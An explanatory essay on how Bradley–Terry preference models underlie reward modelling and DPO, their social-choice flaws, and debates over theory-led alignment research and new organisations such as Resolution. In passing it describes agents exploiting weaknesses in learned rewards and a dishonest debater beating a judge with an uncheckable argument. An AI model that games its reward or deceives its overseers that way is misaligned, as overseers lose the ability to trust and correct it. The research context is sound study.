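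Luce's axiom gives a different reason for the same formula. It requires that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. People then choose each option in proportion to its fixed worth, so odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, compared with 87% under Thurstone's model.

The predictions are so close because the Bradley–Terry formula also describes noisy impressions, but with noise from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. To see why, imagine a clock that is equally likely to ring at every moment. Minus the logarithm of its waiting time has a Gumbel distribution, and multiplying the clock's rate by e^r adds r to this number. Giving A and B the impressions r_A and r_B plus independent Gumbel noise is therefore like starting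 two clocks with rates e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), and choosing the item whose clock rings first. The chance that A's clock rings first is its share of the total rate:

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Bradley notes that the normal and logistic models give very similar results in practice, for example in a 1958 comparison of typewriter carbon papers. They differ mainly when the items are very unequal. If we choose the units so that the two curves nearly coincide, a difference of 5 on the logistic scale gives the weaker item a 0.7% chance of winning under the logistic model and a 0.2% chance under the normal model.

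### Scores without a zero

Scores of 2 and 1 predict that the higher-scored item wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Since adding a constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, comparisons can't determine where zero is. It has to be set by a convention, such as Thurstone's of giving one sample a score of zero or Bradley's of making the worths add up to one.

Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves all of a reward model's predictions unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A high score therefore shows only that an answer is better than lower-scoring answers to the same prompt, not that it is good. If both answers contain dangerous instructions, the comparison records only which one the rater disliked less.

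### From video clips to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without access to the true reward. People watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's total reward was its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward, and its behaviour provided new clips for people to compare. Most of the original tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, and new behaviours such as a backflip took about an hour.

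Christiano and colleagues justified the formula by citing Bradley and Terry, Luce's work on choice and the Elo ratings of chess players, but they also changed it. In the original formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in scores grows. A person can always press the wrong button, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted win rate to 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that neither Christiano and colleagues nor the later work on language models spelled out the assumptions about raters that the formula requires.

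Language model developers replaced the clips with written answers. They typically start from a language model fine-tuned on good examples and change its last layer so that it produces a single number. For a prompt x, let y_w be the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. The reward model's loss is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and does so more strongly when their order is wrong. This is logistic regression on score differences.

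The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If π(y|x) is its probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the model before this stage, the usual aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Bradley's studies ended with the fitted worths, and an error meant misjudging a product. In language model training, a second stage searches for answers with high scores, so it tends to find those that the reward model overrates. The penalty limits this by keeping the language model near answers on which the reward model is likely to be accurate. Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

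### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their derivation begins with the best possible solution to the problem above:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the best solution, we can use the equation to replace r in the objective, which then becomes

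β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The developer can't change Z(x) by changing π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

so the optimal language model contains the reward, apart from Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a realistic model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

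Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has only two answers, A and B. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and their rewards are 2 and 1. Then Z is 3.65, and the optimal probabilities are 0.405 and 0.595. Dividing each optimal probability by the original one and taking the logarithm gives 0.705 for A and −0.295 for B. Both values are below the true rewards by log Z, which is 1.295, so the difference between them is still exactly 1, and the formula still predicts that A wins 73% of the time.

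Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these log-ratios in place of the rewards in the reward model's loss:

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

A developer can minimise this loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested this method on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it worked at least as well as existing methods for controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in single-turn dialogues.

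Z(x) cancels because the preference model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If people instead chose A with probability r_A / (r_A + r_B), rewards of 2 and 1 would give 67%, but adding 10 to both would give 52%, so the developer would have to calculate Z(x). Thurstone's model also depends only on the difference, so Z(x) would cancel there too. The logistic noise determines the rest of the loss, the "−log σ". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that several rival methods apply other losses to the same difference of log-ratios. One of them, identity preference optimisation, aims for a fixed difference instead of always rewarding a larger one.

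Both answers must also be for the same prompt, or their values of Z(x) will differ. A separate reward model doesn't have this restriction. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were too similar for a comparison to be informative.

### One comparison per answer

Bradley and Terry's method was made for a few items that people compare many times. The best-known ranking of chatbots still fits this description, but the data for a reward model do not:

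| Setting | Items | Comparisons | Average comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley's taste test | 4 | 372 | 186 |
| Ranking of chatbots | 130 | Over 1.7 million | Over 26,000 |
| Typical reward model | N answers | N/2 | 1 |

According to Sun and colleagues, the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N. Reward models are fitted to only N/2 comparisons for N answers. Their data are also as far as possible from Bradley's connected design, since each answer appears in only one pair.

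An answer that appears only once has either won or lost its only comparison. No finite score fits such an item best, because raising the winner's score always improves the fit. These cases are normal in reward modelling, although Bradley describes them as "not usually encountered in applications". *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* traces a problem with DPO to the same source, which is that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't always have a unique best fit. Several language models can therefore minimise the DPO loss, although only one of them matches the true reward.

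Reward models can work anyway because they calculate each answer's score from features of its text instead of estimating it separately, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar ones. Statisticians had extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way by 1973, and sports analysts use the same idea to rate a new team from its players before its first match. However, the classical convergence results apply to separately estimated scores, so proving convergence for a reward model requires a different proof.

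Sun and colleagues study a network that takes a fixed *embedding*, a list of numbers representing the prompt and the answer. They prove that its estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that few comparisons involve answers of very different quality, and that training comes close to the best fit.

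This guarantee is weak for datasets and embeddings of realistic size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, and s increases with the smoothness of the reward. If s is 2 and the embedding has 100 numbers, halving the bound takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many comparisons. Real reward models may need far fewer, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

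### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also question whether developers need the Bradley–Terry formula. In *best-of-N sampling*, one use of a reward model, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any reward model that ranks the answers correctly leads to the same choice, even if its score differences predict the wrong win rates.

They therefore tried a simpler method. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, which usually involved selecting the best of 500 answers, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Existing reward models, rather than people, supplied the labels, with random errors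 that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from a mismatch between the formula and the raters, and the experiment doesn't show which method would do better with human raters.

Ranking answers correctly is not enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises an average score. Suppose one language model always gives answers with a true reward of 1, while another gives answers worth 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The second is better on average, by 1.5 to 1. A reward model that scores the answers worth 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 1 and 1.5 ranks them correctly, but rates the first language model higher on average, by 1 to 0.75.

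The Bradley–Terry formula sets the size of the reward difference between two answers by how reliably people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose raters choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one 99% of the time, but choose medical advice with the right dose over advice with a wrong dose only 73% of the time, because they often don't notice the error. The fitted reward difference is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1 for the wrong dose, so training a language model on these scores rewards correct spelling more than a correct dose.

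## What does a reward model learn when people disagree or their preferences form cycles?

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, which is a strong assumption about people's preferences. The model can't represent preferences that form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. It also assumes that the other options don't affect how A compares with B. If two people choose differently, the model treats the difference as random error around a shared opinion, even if they would disagree in the same way every time.

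### Near-copies and cycles

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener picks a Debussy recording 60% of the time over either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, and has no preference between those two. When all three are offered, Luce's axiom sets the odds at 3 to 2 to 2, so the listener picks Debussy only about 43% of the time. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore reduces Debussy's share, though one would expect it to reduce only the first Beethoven recording's share.

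Raters who see only two answers at a time avoid this problem, but it returns if they choose from longer lists. Suppose 60% of raters prefer formal answers, and each list contains two equally good formal answers and one casual one. Each formal answer wins 30% of the time and the casual one wins 40%, so the casual answer gets the higher score although most raters prefer formal ones. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves a more general result for two types of answer. A type gets the lower score if raters choose it less often than its share of the lists, here 60% compared with 67%. (IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives", another name for the property that Luce assumed.)

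In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that individual preferences can form cycles. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose step by step from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in chances and took the larger prize. When choosing between the first and the last, they took the better chance. Tversky had selected his eight participants from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they were prone to such cycles, so the experiment shows that the cycles exist but not that they are common.

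A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A reward model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts a tie for every pair.

### Scores follow total wins

The model's ranking can also contradict a majority preference when there is no cycle. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and all five compare every pair.

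| Pair | Actual result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. Raising an answer's score improves the fit as long as the answer has won more comparisons than the model predicts, so at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If raters compare all pairs equally often, answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by total wins. B has seven wins, A has six and C has two.

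This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same group, with colours instead of answers, and calls the result counterintuitive. One defence of the result is that nobody ranks B last, while two of the five rank A last.

The result also depends on which other answers are in the data, which is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B three votes to two, even though everyone agrees that C is worse than B. If the data contained four paraphrases of A instead of one, and raters had no preference among them, the paraphrases would also come first, because each would win a larger share of its comparisons than B. A developer who generates answers with a language model has little control over how many paraphrases of each appear.

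The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a ranking rule can't avoid this kind of dependence unless it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, lets one person decide everything, or fails for some combinations of rankings. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback. The theorem also covers other ranking rules, so it is a reason not to expect a perfect replacement for the Bradley–Terry model.

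### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the connection with the Borda count holds for any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

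Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families. Suppose this information is worth 20 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so its score is 1.4 lower than the score for leaving it out.

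The comparisons would look the same if the information were worth only 2 points to low-income users, and then mentioning it would lower the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average benefits from such data, however many comparisons it gets. The scores still give the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Thurstone relied on a similar condition for groups of judges. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions about the grant depend on income.

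The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the group of five, the three who prefer A could pretend to rank C above B. A would then have six wins, C five and B four.

### What social choice theory adds

*Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use the theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it when people disagree.

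In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against two of the theory's axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the scores to follow the majority's preferences whenever these form a consistent ranking that the model can represent. The scores learned from the group of five already violate the second axiom. Ge and colleagues proved that reward learning can violate both axioms if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

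A simplified version of their construction shows how a model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose answer A has detail 2 and politeness 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. A majority of 60% likes detail and likes politeness three times as much. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about politeness. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a weight of about 0.27 to detail and zero to politeness. Adding slightly edited copies of all three answers hardly changes these weights. The copy of C is slightly less detailed than C, and more polite by half that amount. The majority prefers the copy because it is more polite and the minority prefers it because it is less detailed, but the model scores it lower than C. Comparing two nearly identical answers has almost no effect on the fit, which depends on the larger differences.

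The proof covers a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and holds even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to scores that are polynomials of limited degree. Their paper *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that Pareto optimality holds if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, although majority consistency can still fail. Pareto optimality always holds if the model can give any answer any score. Real reward models fall between that case and a linear model with fixed features, because their last layer computes a weighted sum but training also changes the features. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often real reward models override unanimous preferences.

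Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, as far as a weighted sum allows, and never overrides a unanimous preference. To use it, a developer has to know or estimate the majority's preference for every pair of answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) tested a different method on real data that recorded each annotator's choices. This method reduced violations by 16% compared with a Bradley–Terry model that used a weighted sum.

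Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average benefit a training method can lose when users disagree. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability

σ( k (u_A − u_B) )

where u is the user's value for an answer and k measures how consistently people choose. With k = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit it achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

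Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. With k = 5, every answer wins about half its comparisons, so a method that sees one comparison per user can't tell which one is A. But A has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

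(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.5 for k = 5. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is larger than this but at most its square, 6.4.

That upper limit disappears if the language model also has to stay close to its original version, as it usually does. The distortion can then grow exponentially with k. In the example that proves this, raters mostly compare each of two unusual answers with a popular third one, so the unusual answers' scores reflect how they do against it. The language model can hardly ever give the popular answer and has to choose between the other two, whose scores are in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can get this large when the compared answers come from the original model.

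### Why pairs can't reveal groups of raters

With one anonymous comparison per person, a developer can't always identify the groups behind a disagreement and give each its own reward model, however many people take part. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if everyone answers at random, so all three populations produce statistically identical data.

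Rankings of all three answers would distinguish these cases. B is always in the middle in the first population, A is always in the middle in the second, and random choices produce all six orders. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the types of annotator. Several comparisons from the same person can also help if the dataset records who made them. In the first population, for example, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

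### Repairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept ordinary comparisons but trained the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which instruction a rater had followed. They measured how often the model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

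| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores for each answer made the model worse on harmful replies until the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. The method has to assume what form the disagreement takes, because comparisons alone don't determine it. Using the low end would also be wrong in the Pell Grant example, where raters disagree because a minority benefits greatly.

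*Nash learning from human feedback*, by Rémi Munos and colleagues, replaces the single score with a network that reads two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. The method then looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, with a penalty for moving far from the original language model. Without the penalty, it always chooses A for the group of five, and it chooses each answer a third of the time for the three people whose preferences form a cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method guarantees the lowest distortion possible from one comparison per user, whether or not the language model has to stay close to its original version. For k = 5, the guaranteed distortion is 2.5.

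The method prepares for the worst possible opponent, and Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that this pessimistic aim is always right for a language model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that the method still averages over people, so an answer that half love and half hate can look the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. They propose giving more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results without a significant loss in overall win rate. Comparing answers directly also takes more computation. Ranking 100 answers requires 100 scores from an ordinary reward model, but a network that reads two answers at a time may have to evaluate all 4,950 pairs.

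Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, avoid most of this cost by adding a cyclic part to the usual score. The log-odds that A beats B become

r_A − r_B + v_Aᵀ W v_B

where each v is a list of numbers that the model computes from one answer, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B trade places. In the simplest case, each v is a point on a circle and the last term is the sine of the angle between two points. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle, with equal scores r, then beat each other in a cycle, each winning 70% of the time against the next. Huang and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that any preference function of this general kind splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a cyclic part that averages to zero.

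Adding the cyclic part improved the result on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23% with Gemma-2B, a small language model. The gain is small, but the benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones, so cycles can have little effect on the score.

Other repairs assume that disagreement falls between groups of people. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues inferred several groups of annotators, fitted a reward model to each, and trained the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. They reported gains for minority groups without losses for the majority. But each reward model has less data to learn from, and a group with 1% of the annotators can count as much as everyone else combined.

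Ordinary training can give a small majority nearly all the influence over a language model's answers. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A 0.41 higher. Suppose the language model originally gave both answers equally often. With a penalty strength of 1 for moving away from the original model, it will give A 60% of the time, but with a strength of 0.1 it will give A 98% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead to give groups influence in proportion to their size. Its method violates pairwise majority consistency except in a limiting case, which some developers may see as an advantage.

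### How common are cycles, and how much do they matter?

The usual feedback datasets can't show how common cycles are. Finding a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three answers, and most answers in these datasets appear in a single comparison. Huang and colleagues claim that real preferences are often cyclic, but they cite Tversky and other research on choice rather than a count from language model feedback.

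If every ranking of the answers is equally likely, the majority preferences of a large group form a cycle among three given answers about 9% of the time. With 100 answers, the chance of at least one cycle is over 95%. Real people agree about many answers, so the true figures are probably lower.

Even a direct count of cycles in the labels could mislead. Suppose a dataset contains one label for each pair of options, each from a randomly chosen member of the group of five. The labels will form a cycle 24% of the time, although neither the majority nor any member has cyclic preferences.

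This example also weakens one defence of the Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training on human feedback satisfies pairwise majority consistency if only one person labels each pair. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is the single person who labelled that pair. In the group of five, the labels match the real majority's ranking only 36% of the time.

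A better defence of the simple model is that people's preferences may be close enough to a single ranking for it to work. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the part of people's preferences that a single score can't represent is small, Nash learning gives nearly the same result as training on a score. The small improvement that Huang and colleagues found is consistent with this.

This defence works better for cycles than for disagreement. Mentioning the Pell Grant and leaving it out are only two options, so they can't form a cycle, and a score difference of about 1.4 reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. A developer who checked how well the reward model predicted people's choices would find nothing wrong.

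## What do researchers expect from borrowing theory, and what do critics object?

Researchers needed a theorem to find the problem in the Pell Grant example. More often, they have needed experiments to learn when a theoretical tool works, as with influence functions and the local learning coefficient (LLC), which rest on assumptions that neural networks break. Critics ask why researchers didn't start with the experiments.

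### Does a theory make experiments go further?

Murfet argues that an experiment supports many more conclusions if it tests a fundamental theory. He thinks the machine learning literature is full of isolated experiments that each came with a story and led to nothing further.

A spring illustrates Murfet's argument. Someone who has measured how far it stretches under 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, and who knows that stretch is proportional to weight, can predict the stretch at 2.5 kilograms. But the same law gives a wrong answer at 50 kilograms, because that weight bends the spring out of shape. Murfet's argument depends most on the premise that the theory still holds in the new case. We can use results from a 3-million-parameter model to draw conclusions about a frontier model only if singular learning theory covers both, and its main theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

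In an online exchange, a sceptical safety researcher agreed that experiments by Murfet and his colleagues had confirmed some of the theory's predictions, but not that they had shown it to be useful. The sceptic thought that almost any test for a large change in a small transformer would have caught what the theory predicted there, and asked whether other papers made subtler predictions. Murfet gave an example from mid-2023, when he used the free energy formula to argue that networks should pass through stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He and his colleagues later noticed one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on regression problems. He doubted that anyone without the theory would have known in advance which of thousands of possible measurements to watch, but he accepted that the theory had yet to prove useful. The sceptic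 said that better predictions of how models behave would be a good reason to reconsider.

### Did steam engines need a science?

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gives the history behind the steam-engine comparison he had made with Pepin Lehalleur and others. By the early 1800s, engineers were running their engines at higher and higher pressures. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. A scientific explanation of how engines turn heat into work came decades later. Hoogland compares the valves to today's guardrails and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities, and expects AI to need a deeper science too.

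Hoogland's own account weakens his argument, because all three safety measures came from practical experience. A theory followed, but the history doesn't show that safety had to wait for it. His best reply would be that engineers could learn from one exploded boiler at a time, while a superintelligent system might not allow a second attempt. That is a good reason to want a theory in advance, but the steam engine isn't an example of getting one that early.

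Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824 by studying heat engines, so engineers did not borrow the theory from another field. The analogy therefore supports developing a theory of learning machines, as Watanabe did, better than it supports importing one from epidemiology or game theory.

### Can theory filter automated research?

Resolution, a nonprofit that Murfet, Hoogland and others launched in June 2026, argues that AI systems could soon produce more alignment ideas than people can check, because they can already run experiments and do some research-level mathematics. The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they want to screen these ideas with both theory and experiments.

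Suppose that 1 idea in 100 is good, and that 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones pass an experimental test. Only 8% of the ideas that pass will be good. If a theoretical check has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the experiment's, 45% of the ideas that pass both will be good. If its errors are exactly the same as the experiment's, the figure stays at 8%.

So the argument depends on proofs and experiments failing in different ways, and they may not. For example, a proof might assume that an AI system can't find a certain kind of loophole, and the experiments might use models too weak to find it. The founders acknowledge that their proofs will cover simplified settings and that experiments could always add confidence. They also expect AI systems to make errors of judgment that are very hard to catch, such as choosing the wrong theorem to prove.

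Published proofs can also contain errors. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in Andrew Critch's 2019 proof of a theorem used to show when programs that read each other's code will cooperate. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. This is encouraging for automated checking, but the error had been in print for seven years.

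Developers who can measure success directly may not need theory to filter ideas. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, using measurable proxies to judge the results. Anthropic reports that the resulting methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. But Resolution's founders want confidence about systems that nobody can test yet, and a good score on today's models doesn't provide that.

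Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, described three ways to study such systems in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced models available, design a small experiment around a problem they expect later, or write down a mathematical model. One of his main examples of an obstacle came from an experiment at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. She fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one, which let a dishonest debater win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says a theoretical model of this problem is easy to write down, but nobody has a good solution.

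Murfet, Hoogland and Irving co-founded Resolution, so these three arguments come from people who now work together and raise money for this kind of research. The arguments could still be right, but they shouldn't count as three independent endorsements.

### The objections

Researchers may choose a theory because it is familiar or convenient. The Bradley–Terry formula was the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, and its algebra made direct preference optimisation possible, but neither fact shows that people choose between answers the way the formula assumes. An advantage of using a familiar theory is that critics have already examined it. Debreu and Arrow had described some of the formula's problems decades before anyone trained a reward model, so alignment researchers had a good idea of where to look.

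Mathematics can also make a claim look stronger than it is. Some introductions to singular learning theory misled readers about how much it explains, as Murfet accepted. The title of one, by Liam Carroll, stated that neural networks obey Occam's razor. Carroll defended it by saying that hardly anyone knew the theory and he wanted readers' attention before adding qualifications. This is understandable, but many readers never reach the qualifications. But a theorem at least lists its assumptions, so a critic can check each one, while purely experimental papers often leave theirs unstated.

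Vaintrob objects to letting theories lead the research. He wants researchers to rely more on experiments and less on competing theories of learning, which he says "fail to account for messy behaviors of even very simple toy networks". Singular learning theory's trouble with predicting grokking supports his view. He doesn't object to the theory's mathematics, since he has estimated learning coefficients himself and has praised researchers in the field for becoming more experimental.

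It is harder to judge whether the work justifies the time researchers spend on it. The sceptic in the exchange with Murfet found it reasonable for some people to pursue basic science, but thought the case for it "considerably weaker than many other more direct theories of change". Someone replied in the same discussion that very few other approaches could support strong claims about a model before its training ends, which matters if the model might be dangerous during testing.

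Timaeus, the organisation most closely associated with singular learning theory, began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year, and said it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters. It aimed to show concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months and to scale to tens of billions of parameters in 2025. In September 2026, Levine's survey mentioned a language model with about a billion parameters, but no safety improvement of this kind. A survey for mathematicians might leave out applied work, so this is only weak evidence that Timaeus missed its goals.

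Some theorists share the worry about time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a post by a member of that team, predicts that the team's work, like most AI safety work, will probably not help much if superintelligence comes soon. The post gives delaying or stopping the race to build superintelligence higher priority than this research. It adds that AI might speed up the research, though it is unclear by how much.

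### Three programmes

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a £30 million programme that invites researchers from established academic fields to work on alignment. The institute's alignment team ran it, and several members of that team have since moved to Resolution.

In a survey dated 13 September 2026, Levine tries to recruit mathematicians without offering them money. It names three properties that a safe AI system should have. People should be able to understand its internal concepts, change its behaviour predictably with simple interventions, and rely on it to interact with people and other AI systems with good results. Levine arranges the survey by branch of mathematics, so that a probabilist or an algebraist can go straight to a familiar subject. The survey includes eight open problems that require no experience in AI safety.

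This arrangement makes it easy to choose problems because of the mathematics they use. Levine is also building a larger public collection of problems. In July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of them in one night, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Plausible relevance is a weak test, because a problem can pass it even if solving it would not change how anyone builds an AI system.

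At least one of the eight problems directly addresses a broken assumption. A deep linear network, which researchers use to check LLC estimates, can learn in steps, with long periods of little progress between sudden drops in the loss. During each of these periods, the network is near a point where the loss is flat but some directions still lead downhill. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, so it doesn't apply there. Levine asks researchers to find a quantity that does apply, and to prove or disprove that it rises each time the loss falls. A solution would connect the Bayesian theory to gradient descent in a case where both can be calculated.

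Resolution is by far the largest of the new theory organisations discussed here. It launched as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a formal verification startup was already using the name. Its founders come from Timaeus and the UK institute's alignment team, and they hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Research directors will run their own areas, which may include singular learning theory, game theory, and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so they could speak out if they mainly find reasons to think alignment is hard.

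Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026) reports that the philanthropic funder committed $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025, though it probably covers several years. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

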